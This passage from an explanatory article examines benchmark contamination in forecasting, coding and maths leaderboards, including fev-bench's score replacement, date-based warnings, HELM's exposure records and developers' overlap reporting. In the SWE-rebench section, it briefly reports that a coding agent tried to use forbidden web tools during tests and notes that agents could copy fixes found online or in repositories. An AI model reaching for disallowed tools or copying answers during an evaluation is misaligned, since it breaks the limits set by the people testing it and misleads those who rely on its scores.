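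The largest gains were on Wikipedia page views, which make up most of TimesFM's training data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore compared the TimesFM models with the Chronos models on the same series. The TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better on Wikipedia but only 0.09 places better elsewhere. The effect is modest and comes from one kind of data, and the TimesFM models may be good at Wikipedia traffic for other reasons, but it suggests that in-domain training can help a model on test data recorded years later. A later test period rules out memorised answers and leakage from shared events, but not an advantage from training on similar series.

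A test on US economic data was less favourable to pretrained models. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compared several methods' forecasts of 101 monthly series from January 2025 to June 2026. AutoARIMA, which fits a standard statistical model to each series, had the lowest average MASE at 0.540. TimesFM-3 had 0.607, which was not significantly worse, but it clearly beat only seasonal naive.

Testing on a later period is weaker than requiring forecasts in advance. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, tested models on hours after 15 October 2026, when the newest of them came out. The researchers produced these forecasts after the outcomes were known, so the dates guarantee only that the models had not trained on those outcomes. For a stricter test, they also scheduled a job that issues forecasts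 while most of the outcomes are still unknown. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark that its developers keep updating, also uses newly recorded data.

These benchmarks need a constant supply of new data. TS-Arena publishes an archive of its past rounds every quarter, including the true values, so that researchers can test models offline. Developers can also train on the archive, which would open a later model's score on those rounds to the same doubts as a GIFT-Eval score.

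## fev-bench: replacing contaminated scores

GIFT-Eval's maintainers use a Yes in the leakage column to warn readers about a model's score, but they leave the score unchanged. The maintainers of fev-bench, a forecasting leaderboard from Amazon, also change the score. If a model has trained on the data behind a benchmark task, they replace its result on that task with that of Chronos-Bolt, one of Amazon's own models. They publish the share of results they replaced.

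### An earlier leaderboard with only a label

The same team had previously relied on labelling alone. The *Forecast evaluation leaderboard* from AutoGluon, an Amazon machine-learning project, compares 18 forecasting methods on 27 datasets. A column called "Training corpus overlap (%)" gives the percentage of those datasets in each model's training data, and models with 0% overlap are marked in green as zero-shot. MTEB's zero-shot score is 100% minus the overlap, so an overlap of 15% corresponds to a zero-shot score of 85%.

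The table ranks models by average relative error, which compares a model's error with that of the seasonal naive rule. In mid-2025, the three leading models had average relative errors of 0.789, 0.791 and 0.795 on MASE, and their training data overlapped with 14.8%, 81.5% and 0% of the benchmark's datasets. Readers could see that the second model had trained on 22 of the 27 datasets, but not where it would have ranked if it had not. A large overlap did not guarantee a good score. Two other models with 81.5% overlap scored 0.819 and 0.894, and the weaker one was less accurate than two classical statistical methods.

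The benchmark favoured Amazon's models because Amazon's Chronos team had used these 27 datasets for zero-shot tests and kept them out of its training data, whereas other developers had no particular reason to avoid them. AutoGluon's *Version 1.2.0* release notes, which introduced Chronos-Bolt, compare that model with competitors on the same datasets and put a plus sign beside models that had trained on some of them.

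### How fev-bench handles overlap

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *fev-bench*, describe a larger benchmark of 100 tasks from 96 datasets. In 46 of the tasks, models can also use covariates, which are related data such as planned promotions or the weather. Replacement works as follows:

1. The developer of a pretrained model declares, for each task, whether the model trained on "any part of the dataset at the same frequency".
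2. The developer submits the model's results and code, and the maintainers rerun the code to check the results.
3. On every declared task, the maintainers replace the model's error with that of Chronos-Bolt (Base).
4. They average the mixed results and show the percentage of replaced tasks in a column called "Leakage".

The declaration covers both in-domain training and test-set leakage, so "Leakage" is broader here than on GIFT-Eval. This matters because 21 fev-bench tasks use datasets from GIFT-Eval's collection. A developer who trained on GIFT-Eval's official training split can answer No on GIFT-Eval, but has to declare the same data on fev-bench. The rule does not apply to models that developers fit separately to each task, since these are supposed to train on the task's training split.

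Shchur and colleagues chose Chronos-Bolt because it was the strongest univariate model (one that forecasts each series separately) with no training overlap when they released the benchmark. They wanted to remove the effect of leakage without penalising the submitted model heavily. They treat failures more harshly. A model that crashes or takes more than six hours on a task gets the error of the seasonal naive forecast, which is usually much higher than Chronos-Bolt's.

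The maintainers, like MTEB's, depend on developers' honesty. In late 2025, AutoGluon's guide for contributors asked developers to mark true or false for each task to show whether their model had trained on its data, and added the comment "Please try to be honest!" In a later version of the guide, developers instead list the datasets they trained on in the model's code. There is no separate status for models whose training data is undisclosed. AutoGluon's *fev*, which describes the software behind the benchmark, includes an example in which code that declares nothing produces a result marked as having no overlap.

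### Skill scores and win rates

fev-bench reports two averages. The skill score S measures how much smaller a model's errors are than those of the seasonal naive rule:

S = 1 − (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_R)^(1/R)

Here R is the number of tasks, and each r is the model's error on a task divided by the seasonal naive error. The maintainers limit each r to between 0.01 and 100 so that one extreme result can't dominate. A score of 0% means the model is no better than the seasonal naive rule on average, and a perfect forecaster would score close to 100%.

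Suppose a model's relative errors on four tasks are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4. Their product is 0.084 and its fourth root is 0.538, so the skill score is 46.2%. The developer then declares that the model trained on the fourth dataset, where Chronos-Bolt has a relative error of 0.6. Replacing 0.4 with 0.6 lowers the skill score to 40.4%.

The new score is exactly right if the model's relative error on the fourth task would have been 0.6 without training on that task's data. If the error would have been 0.45, a fair skill score would be 44.6%, and replacement has made the score 4.2 points too low.

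Replacement can also raise a score. Take a weaker model with relative errors of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.85, for a skill score of 13.9%. If its developer declares the fourth task, 0.6 replaces 0.85 and the score rises to 21.0%, although the model has not improved. A developer could also falsely declare tasks on which the model did badly. A developer who declared all 100 tasks would get Chronos-Bolt's exact score, with 100% in the Leakage column. Readers can easily spot false declarations in that column when there are many of them, but not when there are only two or three.

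The other average is the win rate W, the probability that a model beats another randomly chosen model on a randomly chosen task:

W = (wins + ½ × ties) / (R × (M − 1))

M is the number of models, and the wins and ties are counts over all tasks and opponents. Replacement creates ties because it gives the contaminated model the same error as Chronos-Bolt. Suppose ten models attempt a task. The contaminated model beats the other nine, while Chronos-Bolt beats four. After replacement, each has four wins and a tie, or 4.5 out of 9. The contaminated model's win rate drops from 100% to 50%, and Chronos-Bolt's rises from 44% to 50%.

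Replacing scores can also affect other models' results. If the developers of three models declare the same task as contaminated, all three models receive Chronos-Bolt's error on it. Any other model then gets four wins on that task if it beats Chronos-Bolt, or four losses if it does worse. The skill score does not have this problem.

### What replacement did to the published scores

The table shows the pretrained models' results from the February 2026 revision of the paper. The scores are based on the scaled quantile loss, which evaluates a model's predicted range of outcomes as well as its central forecast.

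| Model | Win rate | Skill score | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% | 0% |
| TiRex | 82.7% | 42.6% | 1% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 77.6% | 42.2% | 10% |
| Toto-1.0 | 70.2% | 40.7% | 8% |
| Moirai-2.0 | 64.4% | 39.3% | 28% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 64.4% | 38.9% | 0% |
| TabPFN-TS | 63.0% | 39.6% | 0% |
| Sundial-Base | 46.0% | 33.4% | 1% |

With 100 tasks, the percentages are also counts, so 28 of Moirai-2.0's results are Chronos-Bolt's. This makes the two models look more alike than they are. They automatically tie on those 28 tasks, and each tie counts as half a win, so Moirai-2.0's win rate against Chronos-Bolt can only be between 14% and 86%, whatever its results on the other 72.

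The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much each model lost. TimesFM-2.5 had a skill score of 42.2%, compared with 38.9% for Chronos-Bolt, and all of its lead came from the 90 tasks where it kept its own results. If it had led by as much on the ten replaced tasks, its skill score would have been about 42.6%, level with TiRex, and its win rate about 79%, still below TiRex's. Shchur and colleagues do not claim that either model is better, because the confidence intervals overlap heavily.

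Toto-1.0 and Moirai-2.0 each lost less than 0.2 points by the same method. Moirai-2.0 had nearly three times as many results replaced as TimesFM-2.5 but lost less, because it was barely better than Chronos-Bolt. These estimates assume that each model's lead over Chronos-Bolt would have been the same on the replaced tasks as on the others, which nobody can check without training a version of the model on other data.

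The Leakage column shows how many results the maintainers replaced but not how much this changed the score, so a reader might wrongly assume that the model with 28% lost the most. The results file that a developer submits includes the model's own error on each task alongside the declaration, so a researcher can use it to recalculate the scores without replacement.

### An ageing replacement model

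The more newer models improve on Chronos-Bolt, which came out in 2024, the more declaring overlap lowers their scores. A future model as accurate as Chronos-2 would have a skill score of 47.3%. If its lead over Chronos-Bolt was similar on all tasks, declaring ten of them would lower that score to about 46.5%, and declaring 28 would lower it to about 45.1%. The second score is below the 45.5% of TiRex-2, Chronos-2's closest rival in 2026.

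The developer would lose these points even if training on the declared datasets had not helped the model. A developer who did not declare the overlap would keep both the model's real lead and any gain from contamination. Score replacement therefore shares part of the problem with MTEB's first filter. The problem is milder here because the model stays in the table and the loss depends on the number of declared tasks.

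Developers whose models use covariates well can lose even more by declaring that they trained on tasks with covariates, because the replacement scores come from Chronos-Bolt, which does not use them. *TiRex-2* (Podest, Pichler and colleagues, 2026) gives separate skill scores for the 12 tasks that have both past covariates and covariates whose future values are known. Chronos-2 scored 42.5% on these tasks and Chronos-Bolt 28.6%, a gap of 13.9 points, compared with 8.4 points over the whole benchmark.

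The maintainers could switch to a stronger replacement model, but this would help weaker models more. If they used Chronos-2, and its average lead over Chronos-Bolt held on the replaced tasks, Moirai-2.0's skill score would rise from 39.3% to about 41.8%, and Toto-1.0's from 40.7% to about 41.4%. Moirai-2.0 would overtake Toto-1.0 only because Moirai-2.0's developers had trained on more of the benchmark. Each change of replacement model would also alter old scores without anyone rerunning a model.

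The maintainers seem to have kept Chronos-Bolt as the replacement so far. They added Chronos-2 to the leaderboard on 20 October 2025, less than three weeks after the first results, according to the update history of AutoGluon's *fev-bench*. But the February 2026 revision of the paper still names Chronos-Bolt as the replacement, and the fev software's description for its 31 August 2026 release mentions no change.

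Another solution would be to compare models only on tasks that none of them trained on. The eight models in the table have at most 48 declared tasks between them, so at least 52 tasks were clean for all eight. This method would not need a replacement model, and developers would have less to lose by declaring a task, since their competitors' results on it would be excluded too. But the number of clean tasks would shrink as more models joined, and one developer with a long list of training datasets could remove much of the benchmark for everyone.

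### Data at another frequency

A developer doesn't have to declare a dataset if the model trained on it only at a different frequency. For example, fev-bench has daily, weekly and monthly versions of M5, a retail sales dataset. A model that trained on the daily version loses its own result on the daily task but keeps its results on the other two. But weekly sales are the sum of daily sales, so the model may effectively have trained on the weekly answers.

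Meyer and colleagues would count this as leakage. Shchur and colleagues do not explain the exemption, but admit that subtler leakage may remain hard to detect. The narrower rule lets developers check a list of named datasets, which is easier than looking for every altered copy. It also results in fewer replaced scores.

The exemption may affect Chronos-2's own 0%. *Chronos-2* lists American solar-power series at five-minute, ten-minute and hourly intervals among its training data, and fev-bench has daily and weekly solar tasks based on GIFT-Eval's data from Alabama. The Chronos-2 team said it had avoided overlap with GIFT-Eval's test data at any frequency. But the ten 28-day test periods in fev-bench's daily solar task cover most of the single year of data, so they may include dates that GIFT-Eval leaves for training.

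Chronos-2's 0% is correct under the rule, and a stricter rule would hardly change its position. Even if replacement doubled its error on both solar tasks, its skill score would fall only from 47.3% to about 46.6%. The Chronos-2 team also trained a version on synthetic data alone, which rules out overlap at any frequency. After the first stage of training, this version had a skill score of 44.9%, below the ordinary version's 46.9% at the same stage but still above TiRex's 42.6%.

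### Amazon's model in other developers' results

Shchur and Ansari are the first two authors of both the fev-bench paper and the Chronos-2 paper, and the replacement model, Chronos-Bolt, comes from the same group. Competitors may reasonably dislike a rule that puts an Amazon model's results into their averages, but the choice follows from the stated criterion. TiRex, TimesFM-2.5, Toto-1.0 and Moirai-2.0 all had some overlap. TabPFN-TS had none and a slightly higher skill score than Chronos-Bolt, but it uses covariates and ran out of memory on two tasks.

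The criterion is rather strict, since a single task was enough to exclude TiRex, a clearly stronger model. The maintainers could have used TiRex's results on the other 99 tasks and Chronos-Bolt's on that one. This would have made another developer's model the main source of replacement scores and reduced the penalty for declaring overlap.

Replacing contaminated scores does not explain why Chronos-2 came first, because it led TiRex by 4.7 points of skill score and the maintainers had replaced only one of TiRex's results. Amazon probably benefited more from having the same people build the benchmark and choose the training data for Chronos-2. *Chronos-2* gives the risk of overlap with benchmarks as one reason for using synthetic data instead of real multivariate datasets, which contain several related series. The developers of TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai-2.0 released their models before the first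 fev-bench results appeared, so they could hardly have chosen their training data with its list of datasets in mind.

### How other researchers responded

Podest and colleagues avoided having scores replaced by training a separate version of TiRex-2 for each benchmark, leaving out any datasets that overlapped with that benchmark. The version for fev-bench is NX-AI's *TiRex-2-fevbench*, which its download page describes as a specialised version of the official model. On the scaled quantile loss, it won 51% of tasks against Chronos-2 (95% confidence interval 41% to 60%), although its skill score was 1.8 points lower.

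This handles contamination better than borrowing another model's results, because every score comes from the model being tested. But the tested version is not the one most people will download, and the extra training costs money. TiRex-2 is small, and its main training run used only two processors, but a large model would cost much more to train.

The separate versions also give some idea of how much in-domain training helps. On GIFT-Eval, the zero-shot version of TiRex-2 had a MASE of 0.697. Another version, trained on data matched to Chronos-2's, which includes GIFT-Eval's training splits, scored 0.678, about 2.7% lower. Neither version had trained on the test splits. The two sets of training data may differ in other ways, so this is only a rough estimate.

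*TS-ICL* (2026), which introduces another forecasting model, excludes Moirai-2.0 and TimesFM-2.5 from its main comparison because of their "high reported leakage rates" (28% and 10% in the Leakage column). It keeps Toto-1.0, whose rate was 8%. There is a case for leaving out Moirai-2.0, since more than a quarter of its published average comes from Chronos-Bolt. The case is much weaker for TimesFM-2.5, which had the third-highest skill score and kept its own results on 90 tasks. The maintainers had already removed the declared contamination from both models' scores, so *TS-ICL* in effect penalised them a second time.

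## Warnings based on dates: LiveCodeBench, MathArena and SWE-rebench

MTEB, GIFT-Eval and fev-bench rely on developers to declare what they trained on. LiveCodeBench, MathArena and SWE-rebench compare dates instead. As in the forecasting tests on later data, a problem newer than the training data can't have leaked into it. If the problem is older, the maintainers can warn readers without asking the developer anything. This treats open and secretive developers alike, but the warning means only that a model could have trained on the problem.

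### Which dates the leaderboards compare

LiveCodeBench takes its problems from programming contests. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing the LiveCodeBench Leaderboard*, every problem has a release date, and readers can limit the ranking to a time window, which filters problems rather than models. They can then look at a model's score on problems released after its training cutoff (the date on which its training data ends).

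MathArena, run mainly from ETH Zurich, began with mathematics contests. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) report testing models within hours or days of each contest. They put a warning sign on models released after the contest.

SWE-rebench, from the cloud company Nebius, tests software repair. Each task starts from a GitHub issue, a report of a bug or missing feature in a real program. The model must change the code so that it passes the tests that accompanied the programmers' own fix. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) compares each issue's date with the model's release date. The leaderboard (SWE-rebench, 2026) highlights a model's result in red if any task in the selected time window predates the model's release.

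| Leaderboard | Date of the problem | Date of the model | Treatment of older problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Release of the contest problem | Training cutoff | Readers can exclude them by moving the window |
| MathArena (contests) | Contest | Release | Warning sign; the score still counts |
| SWE-rebench | Creation of the issue | Release | Red highlight; the score still counts |

On MathArena, results marked with a warning were among the highest ranked. GPT-5 came first with an average of 91.3% over four contests, and Grok 4 came third with 90.4%. All four contests had finished by the end of May 2025, while Grok 4 came out in July and GPT-5 in August. Balunovic and colleagues write that testing on contests held after a model's release eliminates the risk of contamination, but these two models were tested on earlier contests.

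SWE-rebench's table for February 2026 covers 57 tasks. All of them are older than the fifth-ranked model, GPT-5.4, whose version is dated 5 March. The leader, Claude Opus 4.6, came out in early February, so most of the tasks were probably newer than the model. Under the rule, one older task is enough to turn a row red, so the colour doesn't distinguish these two cases. The highest-ranked model that was clearly older than all the tasks was GPT-5.2, from December 2025. It scored 64.4%, compared with 65.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, a difference of about half a task.

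### How the ranking changes with the window

Badertdinov and colleagues published results for two windows, which show how scores change from one to the other. The table gives the share of tasks that each of three models solved, averaged over five runs. I took the release dates from the version names.

| Model | Release | Issues from January 2025 | Issues from March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 31.1% (marked) | 26.7% (marked) |
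| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | 21.7% (marked) | 21.3% (marked) |
| DeepSeek-V3-1226 | 26 December 2024 | 19.1% | 21.9% |

In the January window, the newer DeepSeek model ranks second and the older one, DeepSeek-V3-1226, ranks third. In the March–April window, they swap places. GPT-4.1 stays first but loses 4.4 points. Ignoring all marked results would leave only DeepSeek-V3-1226 in each window, so there would be no ranking. Starting the window on 15 April would remove every mark but leave only about two weeks of tasks.

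The swap in rank between the two DeepSeek models is weak evidence of leakage. The gap between them was 2.6 points in one window and 0.6 in the other, and each gap has a standard error of about 1.7 points from variation between repeated runs. The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty, since there were only about 117 tasks in the first window and 105 in the second, judging by the published percentages. Models also swap places in MathArena's recent results. Claude Opus 5.5 beat Gemini 4 Argon by 86.0% to 82.5% on the August 2026 questions, then lost by 82.1% to 87.7% on the September questions.

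### Release dates and training cutoffs

The training cutoff is more relevant than the release date, but outsiders often have to rely on the developer to report it, and some developers don't. The release date is public and hard to misstate, but it produces more false alarms because a developer may stop collecting data months before releasing the model. If GPT-4.1's training data ended in 2024, both of its marks in the table are false alarms.

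A stated cutoff can cause the opposite error if it covers only pre-training and the developer fine-tuned the model on newer data. Even a release date does not rule out leakage, because a company can update a model that it runs on its own servers. Balunovic and colleagues consider this risk minimal because they test models so soon after each contest that a company would hardly have time to train on the problems.

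### Whether scores fall on newer problems

LiveCodeBench provided early evidence of contamination in 2024. It tested models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic on LeetCode problems grouped into two-month windows of about 40 each, and found that scores dropped starkly after the models' training cutoffs. With 40 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points, so chance could explain part of any single drop. *LiveBench*, a paper by White, Dooley and colleagues on another regularly updated benchmark, cites similar drops on problems from the contest site Codeforces.

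A model's score may also drop on later problems because they are harder. Comparing models with different cutoffs helps to distinguish this from leakage, because harder problems should lower every model's score at the same time, whereas leakage should make each model's score drop on problems released after its own cutoff.

Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school contest. To adjust for difficulty, they used the scores of human contestants at the same percentile in each year to estimate what a model with a given 2025 score should have scored in 2024. Many models beat this estimate, often by 10–20%, and QwQ-32B-Preview beat it by about 40%. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest run by Harvard and MIT students.

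The adjustment assumes that problems harder for people are also harder for models, which may not be true. But the contrast with HMMT makes leakage a good explanation, because a general weakness on newer problems should have appeared in both contests.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of GitHub tasks that people checked by hand, is the software-repair benchmark most suspected of having leaked into training data. Badertdinov and colleagues compared seven open models' scores on it with their scores on the March–April tasks. All seven did worse on the newer tasks, with scores between 54% and 82% as high as on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-V3-0324 had the largest relative drop, from 39.7% to 21.3%, and lost its 4.5-point lead over DeepSeek-V3-1226.

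The general fall in scores is weak evidence of contamination. SWE-rebench collects its tasks automatically, and according to its own description, some may be badly described or impossible to solve, which would lower every model's score. Differences in how far the models' scores fall are better evidence, though a model's score could also fall further because its developer had tuned it to the kind of task in SWE-bench.

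Liang and colleagues tested for memorisation more directly, as described by Prathifkumar and colleagues (2025). They gave models only the text of an issue, with no information about the program's files, and asked which file contained the bug. OpenAI's o3 was right in 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. That is suspiciously high, but some issues may contain strong hints, and a model can know how a popular program is organised without having seen the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

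Recent results from MathArena, which now writes new questions every month from recent mathematics papers, are more reassuring. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that models almost always perform consistently on editions from before and after the models' release. They take this as a sign that their precautions work. It may also mean that few developers train on papers published so shortly before a release, in which case many warnings based on release dates would be false alarms.

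### Separating leakage from changes in the test

The SWE-rebench results give a rough check on whether task difficulty changed. Four of the 13 model entries came out before January 2025, so leakage could not have helped them in either window. Their scores rose by an average of 1.9 points from January to March–April, which suggests that the later tasks were slightly easier. The other nine came out after 1 March, and their average score hardly changed.

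If the newer models had gained a little from leaked January tasks, we would expect this pattern. But GPT-4.1 accounts for much of the difference, and the other eight entries gained 0.5 points on average. The check covers too few models and tasks to establish an effect of one or two points.

Changes to the test can have much larger effects. For the February 2026 tasks, SWE-rebench's maintainers dropped the limit of 80 steps per task and took the worked demonstration out of the prompt. For some tasks, they also supplied the names and descriptions of functions that the tests would call. Kimi K2.5 rose from 37.9% in January to 58.5% in February, overtaking Kimi K2 Thinking, which rose from 43.8% to 57.4%. The new tasks may also have been easier, but readers could not have predicted a 20-point rise from the dates alone.

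In August 2026, MathArena's maintainers made their questions harder by favouring ones that earlier work had left open and a recent paper had resolved. Of the 57 August questions, 25 were of this kind. The maintainers also gave models a local computer with mathematical software that month. A model's August score and its earlier scores therefore come from different tests.

### New problems that resemble old ones

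A newly published problem can still resemble an older one. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for problems from the 2025 contests and found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME problems and one HMMT problem. For example, someone had already asked on Quora for which bases b the number b + 7 divides 9b + 7, which is the core of the first AIME problem. The problems with online matches were mostly easier ones, and the researchers concluded that they did not affect the overall results.

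Date warnings also miss in-domain training. Dekoninck and colleagues measured its effect, although they were trying to create useful training data, not test their safeguards. They used their question-writing process to generate almost 6,000 questions from older papers, had a larger model write the answers, and fine-tuned the small model Qwen3.5-2B on them. On MathArena's April and May questions, its score rose by 2.8 percentage points on ArXivMath, which asks for a final answer, and by 10.6 points on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv, which tests whether models recognise false claims.

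Some of the gain may have come from imitating a stronger model rather than from familiarity with the questions. Still, a developer could do the same with papers published before a model's release, and the model's results on later editions would carry no warning.

SWE-rebench makes such training easy. Besides the leaderboard, Badertdinov and colleagues published more than 21,000 tasks from 3,468 repositories so that developers could train coding agents on them. Training on these tasks may make a model better at repairing software, but it also exposes the model to the format of the test and perhaps to some of the programs. MTEB's label would at least record training on a named dataset, provided the developer declared it.

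### Answers found during the test

A model with web access can find an answer that it never saw in training, so a result without a date warning can still come from a search. SWE-rebench is particularly exposed because its maintainers build each task from a fix that programmers have already added to a public program. MathArena's research questions have the same weakness because their answers are in published papers.

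MathArena deals with this by running models without internet access. SWE-rebench switched off web search for two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, in its February 2026 tests. The command it published for Codex in January does not include that setting, although search may have been off by default. In November 2025, Claude Code tried to use forbidden tools, such as one that fetches web pages, in one or two of 47 tasks, and failed those tasks as a result.

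A third agent, Junie, had no setting for switching off search. The maintainers checked by hand that it had not relied on web search "beyond the task's original GitHub repository". But that repository contains the programmers' fix, and an agent that read the current version could copy it, so the check should also cover what the agent looked at inside the repository.

### Keeping the comparison up to date

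If the set of problems stays fixed, all the leading models eventually carry a warning, so the warning no longer helps readers choose between them. Maintainers can prevent this by adding new problems, but they then have to retest the older models.

In SWE-rebench's February 2026 table, 63 of the 97 rows have no score because the maintainers had not run those models on the whole window. These include Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which would not have needed a warning because they were older than all the tasks. To compare Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, a reader has to go back to a window in which both have scores, where the successor's result is more likely to have a warning.

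Retesting one model is fairly cheap. At the listed $1.12 per problem, five runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on 57 tasks would cost about $320, if the price is for a single attempt. Retesting dozens of models every month would cost far more, and companies also withdraw old models.

MathArena's maintainers instead retire each monthly edition after three months. They have also retired all the contests, partly because of contamination and partly because models had become too good at them. Where a model has not attempted a current question, they estimate its score with the formula

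p = σ(α(θ − d))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, α is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The maintainers estimate θ from all of a model's results, including those from retired contests, so leakage in an old contest can raise a model's estimated score on new questions. For example, if α and d are both 1, raising θ from 0 to 0.5 increases the estimate from 27% to 38%. Such leakage does not affect the scores of models that have attempted all the current questions. Dekoninck and colleagues report that the estimates are robust to various modelling choices.

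MathArena was still active in autumn 2026, with monthly questions up to October and GPT-6.1 Sol in first place at 80.6%. The maintainers had skipped the July edition of ArXivMath for lack of money. Preparing each edition takes about $100 in model use and a day of human review, before anyone tests a model on it.

SWE-rebench has grown from 294 tasks in its 2025 paper to 860 in the collection published in June 2026 (Andriushchenko, 2026, *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard*). AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the benchmark switched from monthly additions to larger batches with an update of 110 tasks from March to May. Larger batches make scores more precise, but it takes longer before a new model can be tested on tasks newer than it is.

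In *LiveCodeBench* (2024), Jain, Han and colleagues promised to add new problems regularly. The version of the paper presented at a conference in 2025 describes over 600 problems, the latest from August 2024. That collection can still show how models of its time handled unfamiliar problems, but it has no problems newer than the training data of a model trained on data from 2025 or 2026.

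## Labels for general language models: HELM, EvalPlus and developers' own reports

Developers of general language models also report scores on fixed tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. These tests are older than every current model, so a warning based on dates would apply to all of them. To distinguish the models that trained on the test data, leaderboard maintainers need to know something about the training data, which most developers keep secret. Maintainers can record any exposure to the tests that is already public, mark the models whose data anyone can inspect, or rely on developers to search their own data and publish the results.

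### HELM's record of known exposure

HELM, a Stanford project from 2022, tested 30 language models on 42 tasks under the same conditions. An appendix to its paper, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, lists 75 model-test pairs in which the researchers knew the model had some exposure to the test data. Each pair has a label, "strong" or "weak", and a reference to the evidence.

| Models | Tests | Label | Evidence |
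|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, including BLOOM and OPT | The Pile, a large text collection | Strong | Descriptions of the training data |
| T0++ | Six, including BoolQ and HellaSwag | Strong | Description of the training data |
| Four GPT-3 models | Six, including BoolQ and HellaSwag | Weak | OpenAI's search for overlapping text |
| Six models that OpenAI built from GPT-3 | The same six as GPT-3 | Weak | Inherited from GPT-3 |

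HELM's labels "strong" and "weak" describe how much exposure a model had, not how good the evidence of exposure is. "Strong" means that the model trained extensively on data from the test's distribution, and "weak" means that it saw only a small fraction of such data. HELM counts in-domain training as contamination even when the developer did it deliberately, because such training undermines the claim that a model can do a task after seeing only a few examples.

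T0++ has its strong labels because its developers fine-tuned it on a mixture of 55 datasets, presumably using the training splits, whereas GPT-3 has its weak ones because OpenAI found text from the tests in its training data. Readers could easily take "strong" to mean more serious contamination, although T0++ had the milder kind of exposure.

HELM also applied a model's labels to models built from it, which the Open LLM Leaderboard did not do with its flags. Of the 75 entries, 36 concern models that OpenAI had built from GPT-3, and the evidence for all 36 is the original GPT-3 paper. Passing labels on in this way is sensible because fine-tuning a model does not remove what it learned from test questions.

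A missing entry is harder to interpret. Ten of the 30 models have none, and seven of these come from AI21 Labs and Cohere, which had not disclosed their training data. Another is GLM-130B, although HELM describes its training data as including the Pile and multi-task data from the same source as T0++'s. That missing entry may be an oversight. HELM has no separate entries for "undisclosed" and "checked, nothing found", so readers can't tell whether a model without an entry was checked or its developer didn't disclose the training data.

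The researchers planned to keep the record up to date on GitHub and asked developers for more information. However, HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Its leaderboards remain online, but the volunteers who now maintain the project will not add new evaluations.

### EvalPlus's mark for open data

EvalPlus ranks models by the share of Python problems they solve on the first attempt. The problems come from two public benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, but EvalPlus tests the models' code more rigorously. According to its notes, developers are responsible for avoiding contamination, and models trained on closed data may be affected. The leaderboard uses one symbol for models with open weights and open training data, and another for models whose fine-tuning data is open but whose base model was trained on closed data.

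According to the notes, open data means that "one can concretely reason about contamination". The symbols therefore show only whether outsiders can check for contamination. A model may be clean without a symbol or have trained on the test despite having the first one.

Olmo 3, a language model from the research institute Ai2 with open training data, shows why the difference matters. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched that data and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark on which Ai2 had been reporting Olmo's results. Olmo 3 would earn the first symbol under EvalPlus's definition. But the search was possible only because the data was open, and the Olmo team has since fixed the error.

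The second symbol is less informative than it looks. Readers could use open fine-tuning data to settle many disputes like those on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but not the one over una-xaberius, where the detection tool's result suggested that the contamination came from the base model.

Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* turns the same idea into a score, with up to 12 points for transparency about training and up to 6 for the model's availability. Only some of the points concern training data, so the components are more informative about contamination than the total.

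### How many developers report overlap

If outsiders can't search the training data, the developer can search it and publish the results. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that anyone who publishes results on a public test should either release the training data or report how much of the test appears in it. They compare this to expecting statisticians to publish confidence intervals with their estimates.

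To find out how many developers did so, they looked at 30 developers and took each one's latest flagship model with published benchmark results as of 1 September 2024. For each model they collected papers, technical reports and web pages, and noted which public benchmarks the developer had reported. They then read these documents and searched them for words such as "contamination", "overlap" and "gram" (as in "n-gram").

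A model passed if its training data was public, or if its developer gave a sufficiently specific measure of overlap for the benchmarks it reported and clearly described the method. Removing overlapping text before training counted as reporting zero overlap. Zhang and colleagues did not judge the quality of the method.

Nine models passed:

- four with open training data: Pythia, OLMo, RedPajama-INCITE and StarCoder 2;
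- five with a published analysis or filtering method: GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Writer's Palmyra X V3 and Apple Intelligence.

Of the other 21 models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro failed because Google gave too little detail about its method. The remaining 20, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and Mistral Large 2, had no analysis.

The researchers contacted every developer that had failed and offered it the chance to dispute the result or publish more. Three then did enough to pass, but most still did not qualify. Without this prompting, only six of the 30 would have qualified.

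A model that passed could still have an untrustworthy score. Zhang and colleagues point out that OpenAI had reported no contamination for GPT-4 on programming problems from Codeforces. Other people later found that GPT-4 solved all ten pre-2021 problems they tried and none of the more recent ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that overlap statistics would have exposed this, yet GPT-4 is one of the nine models that passed. Either OpenAI's method missed the overlap or its analysis did not cover these problems properly. However, ten problems are a small sample, and the newer ones may have been harder.

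Zhang and colleagues had first tried to get developers to use the same benchmarks, tools and scripts. Writer, Meta and Cohere were interested, but few others were. The researchers attributed this to a lack of incentives. Developers still choose their own methods, so the published figures for different models are rarely comparable.

### Calculating an overlap statistic

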